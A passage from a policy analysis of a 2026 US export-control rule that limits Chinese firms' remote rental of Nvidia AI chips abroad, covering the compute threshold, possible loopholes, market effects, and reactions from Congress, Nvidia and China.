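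Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives reports on them. The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence, but the Indonesian company Indosat would need one to buy another 32 racks like those it bought for its customer INF Tech.

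The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent Moonshot computing power above the threshold. The rule appears not to cover chips in data centres inside the United States, since they never leave the country. It is less clear how the rule applies to the deals Moonshot was discussing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If one of them runs Kimi abroad for its own customers and pays Moonshot a share of the revenue, BIS would have to decide whether the computing power is "for" Moonshot.

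Traders may respond by moving to countries that are not on the list. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could also put companies in those countries on the Entity List.

Two other parts of the rule matter less for rentals. If the designer of an advanced chip is from a country that needs a licence, the chip factory has fewer ways to show that the chip is not a restricted data centre chip. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made through a design firm in a third country. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

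### Whether 256 B300s exceed the threshold

Nvidia rates a server with eight B300s at 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip. The total for the 32 servers in the reported contract is therefore:

**TPP = 256 chips × 13,500 × 4 bits = 13,824,000**

This total is 15% above the threshold. The same chips come to 9,216,000 at 8 bits, which is below the threshold, but the rules use the bit length that gives the highest result. Using Nvidia's figure for sparse matrices, 144,000 trillion operations per second per server, would wrongly give 18.4 million.

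The limit falls between 27 servers, at 11.7 million, and 28 servers, at 12.1 million. A customer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by renting five fewer servers, and still kept most of the capacity. In single chips, the limit is 222 B300s or 757 H200s.

Chinese developers have rented, or tried to rent, much larger clusters abroad:

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
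|---|---|---|---|
| Reported Qingyang contract | 256 B300s | 13.8 million | 1.2 |
| Moonshot's scrapped Indonesian deal, if for three years | about 930 B300s | 50 million | 4.2 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | about 2,300 Blackwell chips | at least 83 million | 6.9 |
| Moonshot's talks in Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwell chips | at least 288 million | 24 |

The last two rows use the TPP of the B200, the slowest Blackwell chip in the comparison, because accounts of the deals do not give the exact model. The number for the Indonesian deal is an estimate based on its price.

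BIS's explanation of the rule refers to the customers as both "companies" and "an entity", so it is unclear whether a data centre must add up the capacity it rents to different Chinese customers. A data centre that rents 100 B300s each to three unrelated Chinese start-ups would need a licence if BIS counts them together, but each start-up would be well below the limit if BIS counts them separately. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up capacity as key issues for public comments.

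The threshold affects training far more than inference. Unemployment Labs estimated that Moonshot trained K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, nine to fourteen times as many as it could now rent in one place without a licence. The training run calculated earlier to take nine months on 256 B300s would take more than ten months on 222. But Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 linked chips, so it could run three copies in one data centre and stay below the limit. It would need 37 data centres to rent the 8,000 chips it wanted in Europe while staying below the limit at each one.

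Those data centres would have to count as separate. Moonshot would probably spread its users' requests over all of them, which is a form of balancing workloads. If BIS treats that as a link, the whole arrangement needs a licence even though each site is small. But the owners might not know about one another, and section 744.24 does not require a licence from a supplier that does not know the total.

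### Why the rule changes little in Qingyang

The reported contract in Qingyang is mainly an enforcement issue. If someone brought the servers into China without a licence, BIS had grounds to penalise the exporter even before the new rule. BIS has not published evidence of who the exporter was, and may not have any.

Section 744.24 covers data centres "wherever located", which could include China. Lingmeixin might therefore need a licence to rent out the servers, in addition to the one someone should have obtained to import them. Renting them out without that licence would give BIS another violation to allege, but no new way to find the servers or take action against a Chinese owner.

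BIS's main threat against data centres is to cut off their supply of future chips. This is serious for a company like Indosat, which buys from Nvidia's partners and wants the next generation of chips. Lingmeixin bought its servers from a drinks company, so a ban on exports to it would change little unless the ban also deterred its suppliers.

The licences for the five countries could affect owners like Lingmeixin more, because they make it harder to obtain new servers. A trader who used to order B300s for a Malaysian company and send them on to Shenzhen now needs a BIS licence for the shipment to Malaysia, and BIS can ask about the buyer's data centre and customers. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the rules were meant to stop both smuggling through Southeast Asia and remote access. Neither measure can do anything about servers already in China, and their value may rise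 if fewer new ones arrive.

### How the rule came about

In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written itself.

The wording probably reflects a dispute inside the government. In the week before the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce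 had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed as early as May 2025. BIS did not explain in its statement why it named the Treasury as an author, but it may have been sharing the credit or making clear who would be responsible for the consequences.

Officials had been working on such a rule for months. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the plan before September, when the government was expected to share it with the industry. Later, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people, reported that the rule was almost ready and could help Commerce answer its critics. Jensen Huang's resignation and the Megaspeed affair may therefore have sped up the rule, but they did not give officials the idea.

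Bloomberg's report about Moonshot cannot have given officials the idea for the rule, since it appeared only six days before the filing. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) and ABC News both give the Nvidia scandal as the background. The July accusation that Moonshot was using GB300s in Thailand is a more plausible influence, because it concerned chips abroad and came while officials were preparing the rule. However, BIS's announcement does not mention Moonshot.

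BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual round of public comments before the rule took effect. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, as Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule. The deadline for data centres with Chinese customers falls only four weeks after the comment period ends, so they have to apply for licences or drop customers before they know the final terms.

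### Remote access in Congress

The rule works through the chips because existing export controls cover goods, software and technology that move or change hands. A bill introduced in 2025 by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, would extend them to remote access itself. Lawler argued that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. On 4 December 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis still listed it, under the abbreviation RASA, among upcoming legislation.

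The November rule does much of what Lawler wanted, so the bill is now less urgent. The bill would still give BIS a firmer legal basis, because the bureau would no longer have to treat a new Chinese customer as a change in the use of a chip. Depending on its final wording, it could also cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. A later administration could not repeal a law as easily as the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

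The other chip bills before the Senate are mostly about hardware. They would let Congress review licences for sales to China, require the Commerce Department to track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Tracking chips would do more than Lawler's bill to expose unlicensed servers in a place like Qingyang.

### Chips and rents in the first weeks

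Three people told CNBC on 25 November that, within a week of the rule, sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, 2026). One of them was Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, an online marketplace for AI hardware. He and one of the others attributed the offers directly to the rule, and Duhamel said one seller had given it as the reason. The two people other than Duhamel said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

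This is the clearest effect of the rule so far, because the evidence includes a seller's own explanation and the chips' intended customers as well as the timing. But Duhamel has an interest in telling buyers that his marketplace has plenty of stock. The reports also describe offers, and several offers may include the same chips, as happened among the brokers in Shenzhen.

Stan wrote that data centres in Asia were also trying to rent spare capacity to American customers, and that rental prices had dipped. The rule is only one possible cause of the dip. B200 rents in the United States had been falling from their peak since the end of May, and the first Rubin systems were reaching customers, which tends to make older chips cheaper. The timing fits the rule better for the B300, whose contract rents did not fall until November. But the November figure covers the whole month, including more than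 two weeks before the rule took effect. Separate weekly rents for Asia and the United States would help show whether the rule was responsible, because it should lower rents in Asia first.

In China, sellers asked $2.8 million for a B300 server on 9 November and as much as $3.4 million on 26 November, an increase of up to 21% in seventeen days. In the month before, the price had risen by about 12%. The faster rise is consistent with Chinese companies looking for hardware at home because they could no longer rent it abroad, but it is weak evidence of this, because the later figure is the top of a range and prices had been climbing since spring.

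If prices keep diverging, smuggling will become more profitable. A trader who bought a server for $550,000 abroad and sold it in China could earn up to $2.85 million before costs in late November, compared with $2.25 million on 9 November. The sellers with unwanted B300s have what buyers in Shenzhen want. Licence requirements for Southeast Asia make new shipments harder, but smugglers can still use trucks or suitcases to move out chips that are already there.

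### What Nvidia changed

Nvidia was already putting some pressure on data centres before the rule. On 9 November, Downing reported that the company was imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners, so data centres may have started to replace Chinese customers because of Nvidia's terms. If the quota refers to capacity, a partner with 10,000 B300s in one data centre could rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. The rule soon made the quota much less important, because the same partner now needs a licence to rent them more than 222.

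According to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026), Nvidia also warned its customers about the rule, telling them that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. It then reportedly stopped shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, probably the four that now need licences. A complete halt goes further than the rule requires, since the rule allows shipments with a licence and exempts American companies. Nvidia may have needed time to sort its orders. It was also under investigation over Megaspeed, which gave it good reason to be careful in the region.

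Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company was still studying the controls but that its results should stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. If she is right, other buyers will take the chips that data centres serving Chinese companies no longer want. The losses would fall mainly on data centres in Asia that borrowed to serve Chinese customers and now have to find new ones at lower rents.

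SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Moonshot's $150 million deal in Indonesia would be about 1% of that. Not all of this business is necessarily lost, because a data centre waiting for a licence may still carry out its contract in the spring. Nanos and colleagues also say lenders and suppliers are pulling back from anything related to China. Some of them would have done so after the Megaspeed scandal even without a new rule, so not all of the total can be attributed to BIS.

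### China's response

On 17 November, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights, EconoTimes reported. Trump had left for Asia the day before and expected to meet Xi Jinping there, so both governments had reason to avoid a larger dispute that week.

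Beijing's position is awkward, as it was with the H200. The rule hurts Chinese AI companies, which have few other ways to get Blackwell chips, and it applies to data centres in countries outside the dispute. But it also pushes those companies towards Chinese processors, as Beijing wants. If Beijing retaliated by blocking more American chips, it would worsen the shortage for Moonshot and its competitors.

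### The argument over the rule

Supporters think the rule removes an obvious inconsistency, because a Chinese company that could not buy B300s could still rent thousands of them in Jakarta and train the same model. BIS argues that computing power on this scale can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation wherever the chips are. Many members of Congress had complained about the gap for this reason.

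SemiAnalysis, which had favoured offshore rental before the rule, now expects Chinese developers to train models at home and run them abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. That prediction is consistent with the rule's threshold, which allows many small inference clusters but not a large training run. If it is correct, Washington will know less about how Chinese companies train their models, and those companies will value chips in China more, whether or not the chips are licensed.

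Moving back to China would be slow and expensive, though, because B300 servers cost about six times as much there as in the United States and the Chinese government is still holding back H200s. Developers who could rent 8,000 chips abroad will not quickly find as many in China. The rule can therefore slow them down even if they all try to move. The disagreement is over how long the delay would last and whether Chinese chipmakers would use it to catch up.

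Lawyers for the industry are more concerned with what companies must do by February. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without overturning it, so small rentals remain unrestricted. Morrison Foerster advises data centres to consider separating the capacity they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. This would let a data centre show BIS how much computing power each customer has. If all customers share a pool of chips, it may have trouble proving that its Chinese customers stayed below 12 million.
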